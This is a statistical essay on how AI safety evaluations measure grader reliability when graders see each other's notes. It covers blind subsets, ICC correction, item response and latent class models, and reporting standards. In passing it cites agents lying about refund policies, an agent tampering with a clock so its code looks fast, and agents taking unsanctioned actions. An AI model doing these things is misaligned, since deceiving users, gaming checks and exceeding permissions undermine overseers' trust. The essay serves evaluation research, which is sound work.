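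With yes-or-no labels, a model that lies in a share p of its runs has a run variance of p × (1 − p). Suppose that half the models in an evaluation lie in 10% of runs and the other half in 30%, a difference that most people would care about. The variance between models is 0.01, and the average run variance is (0.09 + 0.21)/2 = 0.15. With perfect graders, kappa on shared transcripts would be 1, but the reliability of a single run as a measure of the model would be 0.01/0.16, or about 0.06. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take 60 runs per model, so large collections of conversations like KnownLieBench's are useful even when the grading is perfect.

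Repeating a run with the same prompt doesn't average out variation that comes from the prompt. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that models respond differently to different prompt formats even at a temperature of 0, which minimises randomness in word choice. Suppose 0.25 of the 0.4 run variance in the earlier example comes from models' different reactions to the prompt and 0.15 from random sampling. Ten runs of one prompt, with a different grader for each, would have a reliability of 0.50, compared with 0.81 for ten prompts with one run each.

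Prompt effects may be smaller than this. In a simulation by Stanford AIMS Lab, disagreement between raters was the largest source of error an evaluator could fix, while changes to prompts largely cancelled out across models on a long benchmark. But a simulation's results depend on the variances its designers choose, so evaluators need to measure their own variances.

When a person conducts the conversation, they are another source of variation, like the interviewer in a psychiatric study. One tester might press the agent to quote its refund policy and expose the lie, while another accepts the first answer. Graders could then agree that the agent is deceptive if they all read only the first tester's transcript, or that it is honest if they all read only the second's.

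Sharing an excerpt causes a similar problem, because both graders miss whatever it omits. In METR's run with the tampered clock, a shortened transcript might contain only the final code and its impressive speed. Two blind graders would probably agree that the agent had succeeded. To measure the excerpt's effect, a team could have two people shorten the same transcript independently and give each version to a different grader. Any disagreement would then reflect differences between the excerpts as well as between the graders.

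Selecting whole transcripts can bias a result as well as add noise to it. If a model misbehaves in 8% of runs and a team publishes the worst of every ten, about 57% of the published transcripts will show misbehaviour. Graders could label all of them correctly and agree every time, but a reader who took the published transcripts as typical would overestimate the misbehaviour rate about sevenfold.

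### When one shared transcript is the right design

Sometimes an evaluator wants to know what happened in particular runs. AISI's finding that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, for example, is about specific runs. New runs could show how likely such actions are, but they couldn't settle whether an agent contacted a real organisation in July. A second investigator should examine the same logs to check that.

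Checking an automated judge also requires shared transcripts. In *Agent-ValueBench*, the judge and the psychologists scored the same runs, so differences between their scores came from the scoring. If they had scored different runs, the comparison would have mixed the judge's mistakes with variation in the agents' behaviour between runs. A team comparing two versions of a rubric needs shared transcripts too, so that it can tell whether the wording changed the scores.

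These comparisons still need transcripts from many runs and several models. A judge that correctly labels one agent's blunt refusals may mislabel another agent's polite evasions, and even a hundred transcripts from the first agent would not show this error.

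## How can a study measure and remove the effect of visible notes?

Suppose a team has finished grading, the second grader could see the first grader's scores throughout, and the observed ICC is 0.80. Under the inflation formula, observed ICC = λ + (1 − λ) × ρ, many combinations of blind reliability (λ) and error correlation (ρ) would give that number.

The team can't tell which combination is right because the formula has two unknowns and the scores supply only one covariance. Adding a third grader who reads the same notes doesn't help if every pair of graders has the same error correlation, because every pair then has the same covariance and the team gets no new equation.

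The variances of the two sets of scores do offer a clue. In the six-transcript example, A's scores have a variance of 4.8, while B's scores after seeing A's have a variance of 4.1, because averaging two judgements cancels some error. If the anchoring model is right and both graders would have had the same variance working blind, the weight on the first score is:

w = (first variance − second variance) / (2 × (first variance − covariance))

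The covariance in the example is 4.1, so w = 0.7/1.4 = 0.5, which is correct. But the estimate is fragile. If B had graded blind and kept every score 10% closer to B's own average, the formula would have given a weight of 0.26, although B had copied nothing. A team needs better information, and the most direct way to get it is to have someone grade at least some transcripts blind.

### Blind grading of a random subset

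The cheapest design adds a small amount of blind grading to an ordinary evaluation.

1. The first grader scores all the transcripts, say 1,000.
2. Someone else then draws 200 of them at random. Waiting until the first grader has finished prevents that grader from taking extra care over the transcripts that a colleague will check.
3. The second grader scores clean copies of those 200, without the first grader's notes, highlights or scores.
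4. The analyst computes the ICC from the 200 pairs of scores. This estimates λ, and because the draw was random, the estimate applies to all 1,000 transcripts.

The parenting study that ten Hove and colleagues use as an example had this structure. The variance components for the reliability estimate could come only from the roughly 20% of parents with several ratings, but the study could then apply those components to the scores of the other 80%.

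A random draw is inefficient when the behaviour is rare. If the first grader flagged 80 of the 1,000 transcripts, a random 200 will contain only about 16 of them. The team could instead regrade all 80 flagged transcripts and a random 120 of the 920 unflagged ones, then count each regraded unflagged transcript 7.7 times in the analysis to restore the original proportions. Oster, Carney and colleagues (2013) took a similar approach to biopsies in *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*. They included extra cases of two uncommon, hard-to-interpret diagnoses and planned to adjust for how common each diagnosis is. The second grader shouldn't know which transcripts the first grader flagged, or that 40% of the batch was flagged, because either fact hints at the first grader's scores.

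Blind grading of a subset gives λ but not ρ, so it can't show how much the notes would have changed the second grader's scores. A team that publishes only the first grader's scores needs only λ.

### Random assignment to blind or visible grading

To measure the effect of the notes, a team can assign each transcript at random to blind or visible second grading. The same second graders should work under both conditions, so that a difference between the conditions can't come from a difference between people. The analyst then computes one ICC for each group of transcripts. The blind ICC estimates λ, the visible ICC is the observed ICC, and rearranging the inflation formula gives the error correlation:

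ρ = (observed ICC − λ) / (1 − λ)

With a blind ICC of 0.60 and a visible ICC of 0.80, ρ is 0.20/0.40 = 0.5. The examination study that gave each script one visible and one blind re-mark used a version of this design.

Random assignment ensures that the two groups of transcripts differ only by chance. Without it, a team might show notes mainly for long or confusing transcripts, and the difference between the ICCs would then reflect the transcripts' difficulty as well as the notes.

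Even with random assignment, a second grader who reads A's notes on half the transcripts may learn A's habits and apply them to the other half. This would raise the blind ICC and make ρ look too small. Grading all the blind transcripts first prevents this, but the second grader then has more practice when grading the ones with notes. Using several first graders, so that nobody sees many notes from the same person, reduces the problem without requiring a fixed order.

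The resulting ρ measures the total effect of the notes on agreement and doesn't separate copied error from shared evidence.

### Locking a blind score before showing the notes

Both designs so far withhold the notes on some transcripts, where they might have helped. A third design gives the second grader the notes on every transcript, but only after that grader has recorded a blind score.

The second grader reads the transcript, enters a score and locks it. The software then reveals the first grader's notes and score. The second grader keeps the locked score or enters a revised one with a short reason. The analyst computes reliability from the first grader's scores and the locked scores. The published result uses the revised scores.

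On transcript 6 in the earlier example, A gave 4. B would lock a 7, read A's notes and revise to 5.5. B would have moved 1.5 points across a gap of 3, so the weight on A's score is 0.5. Regressing the size of each revision on the size of the gap across all the transcripts gives the average weight. The written reasons can indicate why B revised, which the scores alone can't. "I missed message 14" suggests shared evidence, while "A is probably right" suggests copying.

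The revised score may be more reliable than either original score. However, its agreement with the first grader's score is as inflated as in any other grading with visible notes, so the team shouldn't report that agreement as inter-rater reliability.

Oster and colleagues used a similar sequence to decide on reference diagnoses. Three expert pathologists first assessed each slide independently on a standard form. They then received their own initial interpretations and discussed the cases on which they disagreed at a shared microscope until they reached a consensus. This sequence keeps three independent readings for measuring agreement and uses the discussion to improve the final diagnosis.

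The main drawback is the work of having someone read every transcript blind. Graders may also be reluctant to change a score once they have locked it. The measured weight of the notes could then be lower than it would have been if graders had seen them before scoring, and a team that used it to correct older scores given with notes visible would correct too little.

Ordinary marking software can also prevent a study from measuring the effect. According to Leeds Beckett University's *Second marking / multiple markers in Feedback Studio*, a guide to a widely used marking tool, the second marker can see the first marker's comments, and the tool cannot hold two separate marks for one paper. If the markers disagree, they have to discuss the paper and enter a single mark. A safety team using a similar tool would lose the first grader's score as soon as someone replaced it, and could not then compute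 λ.

Graders can still discuss the rubric beforehand. In *The reliability of a quality appraisal tool for studies of diagnostic reliability* (Lucas, Macaskill and colleagues, 2013), three reviewers met to agree on how to interpret each checklist item, but they never discussed the individual papers they were rating. A safety team could likewise calibrate on separate practice transcripts, so that one grader's mistake on a scored transcript could not influence another grader.

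### Correcting an ICC from visible grading

A team that knows ρ from one set of transcripts can correct the visible ICC from another. Solving the inflation formula for λ gives:

λ = (observed ICC − ρ) / (1 − ρ)

An observed ICC of 0.80 with ρ = 0.5 becomes 0.30/0.50 = 0.60.

The formula assumes that both graders have equal error variances. Anchoring breaks this assumption because the second grader's error partly cancels, which reduces its variance. In the anchoring example with λ = 0.6 and w = 0.5, the observed ICC is 0.89 and the error correlation is 0.71, so the formula gives 0.62 instead of 0.60. Estimating ρ from random assignment would largely avoid this small mistake, because the analyst would have used the same formula to get ρ.

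A more serious condition is that ρ must also hold for the transcripts the team wants to correct. A ρ from short refund conversations may be too low for an agent run of several hundred messages, where checking a colleague's claim takes much longer. It may also change if the notes become more detailed or a senior colleague starts writing them. In the exam study, using the ρ of about 0.8 from Greek would have corrected the visible English correlation from 0.93 to 0.65, close to the blind value of 0.66. But a ρ of 0.75 would have given 0.72.

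Without any blind scores, nobody can choose a single correct ρ, but the evaluator can still show how the conclusion depends on it.

| Observed ICC | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

An observed 0.85 (middle row) is hard to interpret because it could come from good graders who barely influenced each other or from mediocre graders who influenced each other a lot. An observed 0.95 is much more robust, since λ stays above 0.8 even with ρ = 0.7.

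The correction also becomes more sensitive to errors in ρ as ρ grows. With an observed ICC of 0.85, raising ρ from 0.65 to 0.75 lowers λ from 0.57 to 0.40. An evaluator who knows only that ρ is "about 0.7" can therefore estimate λ only roughly.

It can be easier to work backwards from the lowest reliability that would be acceptable:

largest tolerable ρ = (observed ICC − minimum λ) / (1 − minimum λ)

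If the study needs a blind reliability of at least 0.6, an observed 0.85 is good enough only if ρ is below 0.25/0.40 = 0.63. Earlier exam studies imply a ρ of roughly 0.7 to 0.8, but the influence in breast screening was much weaker. Grading a transcript with a colleague's written comments visible seems closer to marking an exam, so evaluators should assume a high ρ until they have measured it.

### How many transcripts does a blind check need?

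Bonett (2002), in *Sample size requirements for estimating intraclass correlations with desired precision*, gives an approximation for planning a study of this kind. For two graders and n transcripts, it amounts to a 95% interval of about:

ICC ± 1.96 × (1 − ICC²) / √(n − 1)

For a blind ICC of 0.6, the term in brackets is 0.64. With 50 transcripts, the margin is 1.96 × 0.64/7 = 0.18.

| Transcripts graded blind by two people | Margin around an ICC of 0.6 |
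|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.18 |
| 100 | ±0.13 |
| 200 | ±0.09 |
| 630 | ±0.05 |

A study with fifty transcripts can show that reliability is neither close to zero nor excellent, but it can't distinguish a reliability of 0.5 from one of 0.7. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of transcripts, so halving it takes about four times as many.

Adding a third grader helps about as much as spending the same amount of work on new transcripts. With 150 gradings, the margin is ±0.14 for three graders on 50 transcripts and ±0.15 for two graders on 75. A third grader also makes it possible to tell whether one person is unusually strict.

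Estimating ρ takes more data because the estimate combines the errors in two ICCs. With a blind ICC of 0.60 and a visible ICC of 0.80, the estimate of ρ is 0.5 ± 0.34 if each group has 50 transcripts, and 0.5 ± 0.17 if each has 200. With 50 transcripts per group, the team could barely tell whether the notes had any effect.

These margins are rough. R Documentation's *prec_icc*, a help page for software that uses Bonett's formula, states that the approximation assumes no interaction between rater and subject, such as one grader being especially harsh on invented policies. The formula also ignores uncertainty about how much graders differ in strictness. This matters for an agreement ICC because two graders provide little evidence of how strict others would be. Yes-or-no labels for rare behaviour need even larger samples.

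### The case for letting graders see the notes

Blind grading can make individual scores less accurate. An agent's transcript may run to hundreds of messages, only one of which shows the misconduct. A second grader who misses that message will give a wrong score, which a one-line note from the first grader could have prevented.

Suppose two graders, each working alone, find the decisive message in 70% of the transcripts that contain one, and their chances are independent. Both find it in 49% of cases, exactly one finds it in 42%, and neither does in 9%. If the second grader only confirms what the first one flagged, the team catches at most 70% of the cases. If both work blind and then compare notes, they can catch up to 91%. Notes are therefore most useful when graders share them after searching separately. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because a message that one grader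 overlooks is often hard for everyone to find.

Grading only some transcripts blind can also save time. If blind grading takes two hours per transcript and checking a colleague's notes takes half an hour, a second grading of 1,000 transcripts takes 2,000 hours blind and 500 hours with notes. Grading a random 200 blind and the other 800 with notes takes 800 hours and yields both λ and ρ. A team should time a few transcripts before relying on such savings, because the examiners who saw earlier marks worked no faster than those who didn't.

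Systematic reviews of medical research offer direct evidence on this trade-off. Reviewers have to extract numbers from published trials. Two people can do this independently and then settle their differences, or one person can extract the numbers and another can check them.

Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, looked for studies of how extraction methods affect errors. They found only one that compared independent extraction with checking by a second person. In that study, Buscemi and colleagues had reviewers extract data from 30 trials. Checking left more errors than independent extraction (a relative difference of 21.7%), but independent extraction took 49 minutes longer on average. The choice of method barely changed the pooled treatment effects, and neither method differed significantly from the reference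 result in any of the six meta-analyses.

A later randomised trial, *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019), found an even smaller difference in accuracy. Twenty-six pairs of people each extracted data from six articles, using each of three methods on two of them.

| Method | Errors | Time per article, compared with independent extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Two people extract independently, then settle differences | 15% | – |
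| One extracts, another checks | 16% | about 66 minutes less |
| One extracts with software that links each item to its place in the article, another checks | 17% | 46 minutes less |

The 66 minutes is the sum of the trial's two reported time differences. The odds of an error were 12% higher with the linking software than with independent extraction, a small but statistically significant difference. Showing checkers where each item came from gave the team an audit trail but didn't make the data more accurate, so message numbers in a grader's notes may not make grades more accurate either. The trial's conclusion was that independent extraction may be necessary only for complex items.

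Checking can also leave many errors behind. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (2025), 100 participants extracted side-effect data from 10 trials of drugs or 10 trials of other treatments, then cross-checked the results. Study-level error rates fell from 65% to 45% for drug trials and from 60% to 40% for the others, a drop of about a third. The participants were postgraduate students, according to the trial's preprint, *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024). More experienced people might have started with fewer errors. The trial didn't compare cross-checking with a fully independent second extraction.

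This evidence supports using visible notes to produce a final dataset, at least when the task is to find a number printed in the article. Deciding whether a half-true statement about a refund is deceptive takes more judgement, so a checker has less to check against and more reason to defer. Errors can also matter more in a safety evaluation. One missed attack on a real organisation could change the evaluation's conclusion, while small mistakes in extracted numbers may hardly affect a pooled average.

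The extraction studies counted errors in the final data against a reference standard, which does not measure inter-rater reliability. A team can use verification to improve the scores for most of its transcripts, but it still needs some replication to show how much the scores depend on who did the grading and to report a reliability coefficient.

Mathes and colleagues recommend concentrating independent work on the data that determine a review's conclusions. For their own paper, they used the less laborious method, in which an experienced statistician extracted the data and an epidemiologist checked it. A safety team could similarly grade possible violations and borderline cases twice without notes, and have a second grader check the rest. The team would still need to grade a random sample of the rest the same way as the borderline cases, because a serious violation that the first grader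 missed would be among the transcripts that look routine.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can't apply any of these corrections unless they know what the second grader saw. Medical researchers have had a standard for this since 2011, the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS). Oster and colleagues list its recommendations, several of which are easy to apply to safety evaluations.

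| GRRAS recommendation | What a safety team would report |
|---|---|
| Describe the sampling method | How the team chose transcripts for second grading, and from how many |
| Give the number of raters, subjects and repeated ratings | The number of graders, models, runs per model and gradings per run |
| Describe the rating process, including blinding | Which notes, highlights, scores and machine-written summaries each grader could see, and when |
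| State whether raters worked independently | Whether graders discussed any transcript before they locked their scores |
| Describe the raters' training and experience | Who the graders were and whether they trained together |
| Report estimates with their statistical uncertainty | The form of the ICC and its confidence interval, with blind and visible results kept apart |

Ten Hove and colleagues add that researchers should report all the variance components, not just the ICC. Other teams can then calculate the coefficient that suits their design, such as one for the average of three graders' scores instead of a single score.

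The Quality Appraisal for Reliability Studies checklist (QAREL), which is used to judge published studies, has 11 items, one of which asks whether raters were blind to the findings of other raters. When Lucas and colleagues had three reviewers apply the checklist to 30 studies of physical examinations, the reviewers agreed on this item with a kappa of 0.92. All three answered "yes" for 18 studies and "unclear" for five, and none answered "no" for any study. The problem was therefore that some studies didn't report clearly whether raters were blinded. *Reliability and validity of physical examination tests*, a review of tests for unstable ankles, found the same gap in five of the eight reliability studies it assessed.

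QAREL also covers less obvious hints, such as a scar that helps an examiner recognise a patient. All three reviewers answered "unclear" on this item for 22 of the 30 studies. A transcript can come with similar hints, such as a colleague's highlighting, a file name that ends in "flagged" or a folder that holds only suspicious runs.

The *COSMIN Risk of Bias tool to assess the quality of studies*, which a panel of measurement experts developed for health research, is stricter when a study does not clearly report blinding. A study gets the top rating for blinding only if it provides evidence that the scorers did not know the other scores. If this is unclear, the rating is "doubtful", and if they did know the other scores, it is "inadequate". Reviewers using the tool also specify which parts of the measurement the study repeated, for example only the scoring of the same images. For a safety evaluation,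 this would mean stating whether the second grader scored the same run or a new one.

*Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to combine the GRRAS and COSMIN standards into a single reporting guideline. The literature review for the new guideline will exclude data on the reliability of automated systems, so the guideline may offer little help to teams whose graders work from an automated judge's notes.

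A safety team could report the essentials in a few sentences: "Grader A scored 1,000 transcripts. Grader B scored a random 200 without access to A's notes or scores. ICC(A,1) was 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.51 to 0.69. B then read A's notes and revised 38 scores, and the results use the revised scores." If B had graded only with A's scores visible, the team would instead say so and give the range of λ for several values of ρ next to the observed ICC.

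## Which statistical models allow graders' errors to be related?

The inflation formula corrects one coefficient for one pair of graders. An evaluation that compares AI agents across many scenarios needs a more general model that estimates each agent's tendency to misbehave from all the scores at once. Psychometricians developed such models for exams, where each student answers several questions and several people mark each answer. In a safety evaluation, agents correspond to students, scenarios to questions, and transcripts to answers.

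### One transcript counted ten times

An item response model treats every score as evidence about an underlying trait, such as a student's ability or an agent's tendency to lie. The standard version for graded answers, the facets model, adds up three influences on a yes-or-no label:

log-odds of "yes" = agent's tendency to lie + scenario's pressure to lie + grader's readiness to say yes

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a yes to the chance of a no. Given these three quantities, the facets model treats all labels as independent, even those that different graders gave the same transcript.

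A model that counts each grader's label as separate evidence can be badly wrong. In the earlier example, half the agents lie in 10% of runs and the other half in 30%. If an agent lies in its only run, the odds are 3 to 1 that it belongs to the more deceptive half. The odds are still 3 to 1 after ten graders read the transcript and correctly label it a lie, because all ten labels describe the same run. The model would instead multiply ten 3s together and get odds of 59,049 to 1.

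Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002) explain in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items* that facets models appear to measure a student with unlimited precision as the number of raters grows, even though the student answers no more questions. They cite simulations by Donoghue and Hombo in which the standard errors were too small with only two raters per answer. Reliability can be overstated in the same way. With the variances used earlier to compare graders and runs, ten graders' scores of one run have a reliability of 0.41 as a measure of the agent, but treating them as scores of ten separate runs would give 0.81.

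*Rater Effects and Double Scoring in IRT Proficiency Estimation* (Song, LeBeau and Lee, 2021) describes two fairly simple fixes. The first is to add or average the graders' scores before fitting the model, so that each transcript counts once. The standard errors are still somewhat too small, because the combined score has more categories than the original rubric. The second, a correction by Bock, Brennan and Muraki, multiplies the weight of the ratings by the ratio of the error variance under independence to the correct error variance. In the example, these variances are 0.07 and 0.43, so the ten gradings count as about 1.6. This formula applies only when each question has its own raters, and other designs need their own version.

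### The rater bundle model

Wilson and Hoskens treat all the ratings of one response as a bundle and add parameters for how strongly those ratings are associated. For two graders and a yes-or-no label, a simple model of this kind gives each of the four possible pairs of labels a weight, then divides each weight by the sum of all four to get the pair's probability.

| Grader A | Grader B | Weight | Probability if δ = 0 | Probability if e^δ = 16 |
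|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Yes | No | e^a | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| No | Yes | e^b | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Yes | Yes | e^(a + b + δ) | 0.04 | 0.40 |

Here a is the log-odds that A says yes when B says no, and b is the log-odds that B says yes when A says no. Both depend on the agent, the scenario and the grader, as in the facets model. If the dependence parameter δ is zero, the graders are independent and the model is an ordinary facets model. In the example, e^a and e^b are both 1/4, so if e^δ is 16, B says yes to 20% of the transcripts where A says no and 80% of those where A says yes.

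In the bundle model, some of the graders' agreement comes from reading the same transcript, so less of it counts as evidence about the agent. Patz and colleagues report that Wilson and Hoskens estimated lower reliability with this model than with the facets model, on both simulated and real data.

Graders can produce a large δ without copying each other. Two careful blind graders would agree more than the agent's general tendency predicts, because both could see whether it lied in this particular run. To measure the effect of notes, a team would have to estimate δ separately for blind pairs and for pairs with visible notes, then compare the two.

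Scores can still be useful for some purposes when the model ignores the dependence between graders' errors. In *Rater effect comparability in local independence and rater bundle models*, Wolfe and Song (2014) fitted both kinds of model to real ratings. The bundle model was better at identifying severe and lenient raters, but the two gave consistent results about which raters were inaccurate or overused the middle of the scale.

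The bundle model becomes unwieldy as graders are added. Six graders form 15 pairs, so a separate parameter for each pair in each of eleven scenarios would mean 165 parameters. More score categories add to the number. Two graders using a five-point scale can produce 25 combinations of scores, and fully describing their association takes 16 parameters, compared with one for a two-point scale. Molenaar, Uluman and colleagues (2021), in *The Hierarchical Rater Thresholds Model for Multiple Raters and Multiple Items*, note that the usual estimation method eventually becomes infeasible.

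### Replacing the pairs with a random effect

Wang, Su and Qiu (2014), in *Item response models for local dependence among multiple ratings*, avoid this growth by adding a random effect to the facets model:

log-odds of "yes" = the three facets terms + u

All graders of a given transcript share the same value of u, which varies from one transcript to the next. The model estimates the variance of u for each scenario, and a larger variance means stronger dependence between graders' errors. This requires one parameter per scenario, however many graders there are.

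For example, suppose the three facet terms add up to zero, and u is 2 for half the transcripts and −2 for the other half. Each grader says yes to 88% of the first half and 12% of the second. Two graders then agree on 79% of the transcripts, compared with 50% if u were always zero. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, the model estimated the true parameters well, while models that ignored the dependence gave poor estimates of both the parameters and the test's reliability.

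An earlier application is unusually close to visible grading. In *Item response modeling of inter- and intra-rater variations in severity* (2012), Wang analysed proposals from 46 Taiwanese high schools seeking grants for creativity education. Twelve experts were encouraged to share their views, then scored each proposal's four parts on a five-point scale. The random-effect model fitted these scores well, but without a blind group it can't separate agreement caused by sharing views from agreement caused by a proposal's real strengths.

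The random effect is also the same for every pair of graders and can only increase their agreement. It can't represent a second grader who deliberately contradicts the first, which the bundle model can represent with a negative δ.

### The hierarchical rater model

Patz and colleagues add a layer between the agent's trait and the graders' scores. Each response has an ideal rating, which is the score that a perfectly consistent and unbiased grader would give it. The trait affects the ideal rating, and each grader then reports the ideal rating with some error. The chance that a grader gives score k is proportional to:

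exp(−(k − ideal rating − φ)² / (2ψ²))

The grader's bias is φ, which is negative for a severe grader on a test where high scores are good. The grader's inconsistency is ψ. Patz and colleagues estimated both for the graders of a Florida mathematics test. The next table shows how, according to these estimates, three of those graders would score a response whose ideal rating is 1 on a scale from 0 to 2.

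| Rater | φ | ψ | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 13 | −0.07 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| 16 | −0.25 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.13 |

All three raters would give the ideal rating more often than any other score, but Rater 16 would give it only slightly more than half the time. A safety team could use such estimates to decide which raters need more training.

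The extra layer also limits how much precision more graders can add. They can estimate a transcript's ideal rating more exactly, but that is still one rating from one run. In the example of the lying agents, even certainty about the transcript leaves the odds at 3 to 1. Patz and colleagues cite a proof by Mariano that the standard error of the trait cannot be smaller than it would be if the ideal ratings were known. If all the distributions are normal, the model gives the same result as the earlier reliability formula for n runs and m graders.

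In real ratings, extra graders can add little to the precision of an ability estimate. The Florida data covered 557 students and eleven questions, with six ratings of every answer. Patz and colleagues compared the width of the 95% interval around each of five students' estimated ability under three amounts of data.

| Data | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|
| 3 questions, 2 ratings each | 2.47 |
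| 11 questions, 2 ratings each | 1.71 |
| 11 questions, 6 ratings each | 1.69 |

Adding eight questions narrowed the interval by almost a third, while tripling the number of ratings barely changed it. The interval widened for two of the five students, perhaps because raters working under different arrangements disagreed about those students' answers.

On the full Florida data, the hierarchical model also fitted far better than the facets model. It scored 35,198 on the Bayesian information criterion, compared with 55,667 for the facets model. This criterion measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower scores are better. Some of the improvement may come from allowing raters to differ in consistency, which the facets model doesn't do.

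Patz and colleagues simulated data for 500 students, five questions and three raters, so they knew the students' true abilities. The hierarchical model's intervals contained the true values for all five students whose intervals they report, while the facets model's narrower intervals missed the weakest and strongest of the five. The test favoured the hierarchical model because Patz and colleagues had used it to generate the data. Song and colleagues also found in simulations that the hierarchical model estimated ability more accurately than a standard item response model when each answer had two ratings.

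John Michael Linacre, who introduced the facets model, questions the idea of an ideal rating. In *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective*, he argues that each rating provides new information about the person if raters are independent experts with their own perspectives, but extra ratings add none if raters are more like scoring machines that should all produce the same number. He thinks real raters are somewhere in between. This is a fair objection to assuming one correct score for "how manipulative was the agent?", but it doesn't make ten gradings of one run as informative as ten runs.

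### Why the ideal rating doesn't solve copying

The hierarchical model still assumes that graders' errors are independent once the ideal rating is known. This assumption can hold when two blind graders misread different messages, but it fails when a second grader adopts the first one's mistake.

Nobody observes the ideal rating, so the model estimates it from the scores. Patz and colleagues describe it as essentially a "consensus rating". If grader A wrongly gives a transcript 0 and grader B copies the 0, their agreement counts as evidence in the model that 0 is correct. Repeated copying makes both graders look consistent and makes a blind grader who disagrees with them look erratic.

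Newer models don't necessarily allow graders' errors to be related. *Bayesian Nonparametric Models for Multiple Raters* (Mignemi and Manolopoulou, 2024) allows for clusters of similar raters and drops the assumption that abilities and rater biases follow a single normal distribution. But it still assumes that the true score, the rater's bias and the remaining error are independent of one another.

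### Labels with no known truth

The models so far estimate an agent's trait from several scenarios. An evaluator who only wants to know which transcripts contain a lie and how accurate each grader is can use the Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979, which estimates both without an answer key. As Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) explain in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, the model gives every item a hidden true label and every rater a table of error rates, showing how often the rater gives each label to items of each true type.

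For two graders and a yes-or-no label, the chance that both say yes is:

P(both yes) = π × s_A × s_B + (1 − π) × f_A × f_B

Here π is the share of transcripts that contain a lie, s is the chance that a grader flags a lie, and f is the chance that the grader flags an honest transcript. Multiplying the two graders' rates assumes that their errors are independent given the true label.

Labels from two graders are not enough to estimate this model, which has five unknowns: π, two values of s and two values of f. The two graders' labels can combine in four ways, but the proportions of the four combinations must add up to 1, so only three are free. In the earlier example, A and B both said yes to 8 of 100 transcripts, only A said yes to 4, only B to 6, and neither to 82. Two very different explanations fit these numbers exactly.

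| | No false alarms | No missed lies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of transcripts with a lie | 21% | 7.7% |
| Lies that A misses | 43% | 0% |
| Lies that B misses | 33% | 0% |
| Honest transcripts that A flags | 0% | 4.7% |
| Honest transcripts that B flags | 0% | 6.8% |

If each grader is more likely to flag a lie than an honest transcript, any lie rate between these two is also possible. So graders who miss many lies and graders who miss none could both produce the same kappa of 0.56. Allowing the errors to be related adds two more unknowns, one for lies and one for honest transcripts, and widens the range further.

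Software may still return a single answer. The R package *rater*, by Pullin and colleagues, starts from a weak assumption that raters are right about 60% of the time, which counts about as much as eight earlier ratings for each true label. With only two graders, the estimated lie rate would depend partly on such assumptions, no matter how many transcripts the team had.

### What more graders add

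The number of free proportions grows quickly with the number of graders.

| Graders | Free proportions | Unknowns if errors are independent | Unknowns if every pair can have related errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 31 |
| 6 | 63 | 13 | 43 |

Three graders are enough if their errors are independent. If every pair can have related errors, it takes five graders to have as many proportions as unknowns, and even that doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

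Adding a third grader can also produce a confident but wrong result. Suppose half the transcripts contain a lie, and A, B and C would each label 80% correctly if they worked alone. B copies every label from A, while C labels without seeing the others' work. A and B then always agree, and each agrees with C on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of transcripts. The Dawid-Skene model treats A's labels as the truth, so it estimates that A and B are always right and that C, who is just as accurate, is right only 68% of the time. These estimates fit the data perfectly, so no test of fit could detect the error.

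A fourth grader helps if the team knows who saw whose notes. If C and D are both blind, an analyst can combine A's and B's labels into one label with four values: both yes, only A, only B and neither. The model then has three sources, with 11 unknowns and 15 free proportions from which to estimate them. The analyst can estimate how A's and B's errors are related if C's and D's errors are independent of theirs and of each other's.

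Even blind graders may make related errors, because some lies are harder for everyone to spot. A dependent latent class model can allow for this with a random effect for each transcript's difficulty, much like u in the model by Wang and colleagues. The extensions of the Dawid-Skene model in *rater* share information between graders or simplify their error tables, but still treat the errors as independent given the true label.

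### What known answers and blind scores add

When the correct answers are known, two graders are enough to estimate how often each one errs and how strongly their errors are related. On transcripts known to contain a lie, the analyst can count how often grader A misses it, how often grader B does, and how often both do. Honest transcripts provide the same three proportions for false alarms. The six proportions match the six unknowns, which are two error rates for each grader and one measure of dependence for each type of transcript.

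Suppose a team plants 50 lies, and graders A and B each miss 10. If their errors were independent, they would both miss about two of the same lies. If B had copied half of A's labels, they would both miss about six. Independent graders would share six or more misses only about 0.2% of the time, so even a modest test set could reveal strong dependence. However, planted lies may be easier to spot than natural ones, which would make the graders' error rates look too low.

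Comparing blind second scores with visible ones can show how often a grader copies, but it doesn't narrow the range of possible lie rates. In the earlier copying example, B disagreed with A half as often when A's labels were visible, which implies that B copied half of them. Under this model, the visible proportions depend only on the blind ones and the copying rate, so they contain no new information about the truth. This holds even though the visible group adds three free proportions, for a total of six, and there are only six unknowns, including the copying rate. The lie rate could still be anywhere from 7.7% to 21%.

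### Choosing a model

The models differ in the data they need and in what an evaluator has to take on trust.

| Model | Data needed | Software or method | Assumption that the scores alone can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater bundle | Several scenarios per agent and a few graders with many transcripts in common | Marginal maximum likelihood | Whether extra agreement comes from the transcript or from copying |
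| Facets with a random effect | Several scenarios per agent and overlapping graders | WinBUGS | The same question, and that all pairs are equally dependent |
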